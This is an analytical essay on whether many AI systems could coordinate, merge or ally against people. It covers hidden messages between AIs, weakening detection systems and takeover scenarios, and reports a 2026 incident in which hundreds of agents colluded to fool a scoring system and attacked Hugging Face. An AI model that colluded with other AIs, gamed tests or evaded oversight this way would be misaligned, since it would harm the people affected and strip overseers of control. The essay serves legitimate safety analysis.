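If the computing used in the largest training runs keeps growing about fivefold a year, it will reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030, six years before the date Karnofsky assumed. The growth may slow before then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that once the top companies use a much larger share of the world's chips, their computing will depend more directly on how fast the world makes them. Even 10³⁰ operations might not produce an AI as capable as a person, since nobody knows how much training that takes.

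### Merging instead of bargaining

Large numbers help only if the copies and their allies can act together. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks AIs will probably coordinate more easily than people do, and on a larger scale. His essay *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests they might even merge into a single agent by combining their goals.

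Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce their contracts and worry about what the other side is hiding. They can avoid some of this by merging, but then they have to make sure the managers of the larger company serve its owners. Two AIs could build a third AI to carry out their joint goals and hand everything over to it. If they could check its goals first, they would not have to trust each other afterwards.

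Suppose two AIs are competing for 100 computers. One has a 70% chance of winning a fight and the other 30%, but the fight would destroy 20 of the computers. On average the stronger AI would end up with 56 and the weaker with 24. If they merge instead, they keep all 100, so any division that gives the stronger AI between 56 and 76 leaves both better off than fighting would.

The weaker AI's willingness to merge would depend on how the two goals were combined. The simplest way is to add them with weights, such as 0.7 for the stronger AI's goal and 0.3 for the weaker AI's. But if every extra computer is equally useful for either goal, the new AI gets the highest total by using all 100 computers for the stronger AI's goal, which leaves the weaker AI with nothing. The weaker AI would therefore refuse the merger unless the agreement also fixed each side's share.

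The economist Robin Hanson compared living among advanced robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees mostly need their neighbours to obey the law, so Hanson wanted robots to use the same laws among themselves as they use with people. Dai replies that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace, so preserving human institutions would not protect us.

He also concludes that a corrigible AI, which lets people shut it down or change it, apparently could not merge with one that does not accept human control. Making an AI safer in this way might therefore make it less competitive. This is a serious problem for the coalition argument, because people's safest AI allies might be limited to ordinary bargaining while their opponents merged. They could still coordinate through the people who control them, but only at human speed.

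Merging remains a hypothesis about future AIs. Today's models don't have their goals written down where another AI could read them and combine them with its own, and developers can't reliably identify those goals either. An AI might also misrepresent its goals to the other AI. The ability to coordinate could improve gradually, in which case people would see AIs make increasingly reliable agreements before any merged.

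### Alliances among AIs with different goals

AIs might also cooperate against people without merging. Brin and others hope to prevent this by rewarding AIs for informing on one another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that such rewards would fail even if the AIs had no loyalty to one another.

The essay describes several ways superintelligent AIs might conspire. They could hide messages in ordinary text, or inspect one another's code before building a successor that served all of them. They might also coordinate without communicating. If there is a best way to reason, very capable AIs should all come close to it, so each could predict the others' actions by considering what it would do itself. People could not take part in such an agreement because they reason differently and could not verify the successor's goals.

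The essay's main argument does not depend on any of these methods. Its example is a tribe whose land two rival colonial powers both want. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one power trap the other. But the two powers talk to each other much more often than either talks to the tribe, and they have many other things to trade. They find out about the offer, reach a better deal between themselves and leave the tribe out. The essay predicts that AIs will likewise exclude people, because AIs can negotiate with one another faster and more precisely than with us.

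Although European powers had fought one another for centuries, they divided most of Africa among themselves in the late nineteenth century, largely by treaty. Few of the treaties gave Africans any say.

In Mexico, the Tlaxcaltecs joined Cortés against the Aztecs, even though they spoke the Aztecs' language and knew their customs, and could talk to Cortés only through interpreters. Easy communication helps an alliance, but it does not determine who joins it. An AI that was losing to another AI might likewise prefer people as allies, particularly if they could offer it chips and electricity. The Tlaxcaltecs later lost power, which is a reason for both sides to be careful about such a deal.

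A different objection, made in the first comment on the essay, is that AIs with at least some concern for people could form a coalition around that common interest, much as the Allies in the Second World War had democracy in common. AIs without it would have to form a coalition of necessity, like Germany and Japan. The comparison is not exact, since the Soviet Union was an Ally but not a democracy. Still, the objection is important because it shows that "AIs against humanity" is only one way the sides could form. A conflict with AIs and people on both sides seems at least as likely, provided that some of the AIs are reliable.

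### Why such an alliance might fail

An AI thinking of joining a conspiracy has to consider whether the others will keep it secret. Suppose ten AIs with different goals each have a 90% chance of staying loyal, and one informer is enough to expose them all. If they decide independently, the conspiracy has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of staying secret. With 1,200 members, each would need to be 99.9% reliable for a 30% chance.

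Copies of one model do not decide independently, so if one copy would stay loyal, nearly all of them may. A large conspiracy of copies is therefore much more likely to hold together than these figures imply, but an argument or reward that persuaded one copy to inform might also persuade them all.

Conflicting goals become a bigger problem as victory gets closer. Two AIs that want to use the same computers for different purposes can agree to remove human control and still disagree about what comes next. If one expects to be weaker afterwards, it has a reason to keep people able to oppose the other. The winners of the First Balkan War fought each other soon after defeating their common enemy.

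An alliance of AI systems could fail because its members share the same flaws, even if they trust one another completely. Different models may have learned from much of the same text, and developers often train them in similar ways. A method that detects or disables one may therefore work on several. The risk is the same for a coalition that protects people as for one that attacks them.

The AIs would also depend on a small number of places and suppliers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15%. GPUs are the chips that most AI models run on, and a cluster is a large group of them working together. Two governments therefore had authority over about 90% of this capacity. If both cut the power, they could hurt nearly any AI alliance, but they would also switch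 off most of the AIs helping people.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence so far of AI agents coordinating without permission comes from July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI evaluation organisation METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

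This is strong evidence that large numbers of AI agents can organise themselves. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, researchers designed the teams, and adding agents beyond about five or seven brought little benefit. In this case, hundreds of agents divided up work that nobody had told them to do together and reached some results that none could have reached alone. These agents had far more time and computing than the teams in the experiments, so the two findings are compatible.

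The agents also avoided the free riding that weakens human coalitions. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Each of the ten states in the earlier balancing example would have refused a similar sacrifice.

But the incident is only weak evidence about AIs with different goals. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents were also working on the same kind of problem and had the same goal, a passing score on a test, so they had little to bargain over. A conspiracy among AIs from rival companies would have to overcome differences that these agents did not have.

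The agents united to fool an automated scoring system rather than to act against people, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. About 58% of the agents in contact with one another took part, but most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in the same set of tests never joined the group. Many may not have come across it.

The agents' similarity was also a weakness. They believed the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers, and hundreds of them worked for days to get around this check, which did not exist as far as the investigators know. A more varied group might have included an agent that doubted the check was real. The investigators had to use AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records, so some details may be wrong, but there is little doubt about the scale of the coordination.

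### What people control and what they depend on

Unlike a mammoth herd, people can study a failed attack, use their own AI systems against a hostile one, and cut off its access to the chips and power stations they own.

Owning the chips helps only if people know what is running on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced public estimates of how much computing five of the top developers use for research, training and running models. Such estimates can show that a company has far more computing than its rivals, but not whether a few thousand of its agents are doing something it did not ask for.

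Millidge argues that if there are many AIs and none can take over alone, developers can correct their mistakes in the next model, whereas they would have only one chance with a singleton. A dangerous AI might then be manageable, as criminals are in a society where most people obey the law. He adds that this works only if attacking is not much easier than defending and most of the other AIs are reliable. Competition could also make the reliable AIs less reliable over time, because an AI that spends some of its resources on helping people may be outcompeted by one that does not. The coalition could therefore restrain the strongest AI while its own members gradually stopped serving human interests.

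The incumbent's main weakness is that it increasingly needs the systems it might have to fight. The Aztecs did not depend on Cortés for essential services. If AI agents run a country's payments, deliveries and software, switching them off would harm the country immediately, while the danger from leaving them on would still be uncertain.

A government that weighed the two would shut the systems down when

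pL > c

where p is the probability that they are about to attempt a takeover, L is the loss if they do, and c is the cost of a shutdown. Suppose L is 1,000. If a shutdown costs 10, a 1% suspicion is enough to justify it. If dependence raises the cost to 200, the government needs to be more than 20% sure. An AI that behaved well most of the time could stay below that level for years, and by then the cost might have risen again.

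Cotra describes one way this could lead to a takeover. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. The company keeps supplying them with computers and gives them more of the work of building new models, which join the operation. By the time the agents control the company, governments and armies may depend on its AI. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within about six months of the August 2026 report.

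She also writes that the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway from the cheating people had seen from AIs six months earlier to a full takeover. This is one well-informed person's impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. Her later steps require people to keep handing over control while missing or ignoring the signs. This is plausible, since the rulers of Bengal gave up power to the East India Company in stages, but each handover would give people another chance to stop.

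A country with several AI suppliers could shut one system down more easily. If another company's AI could take over payments and deliveries within a day, the loss from shutting down the first system might fall from 200 to 20, and a 2% suspicion would be enough to justify doing so. The replacement would have to be different enough not to share the suspected flaw, and it would need computers that the first AI did not control.
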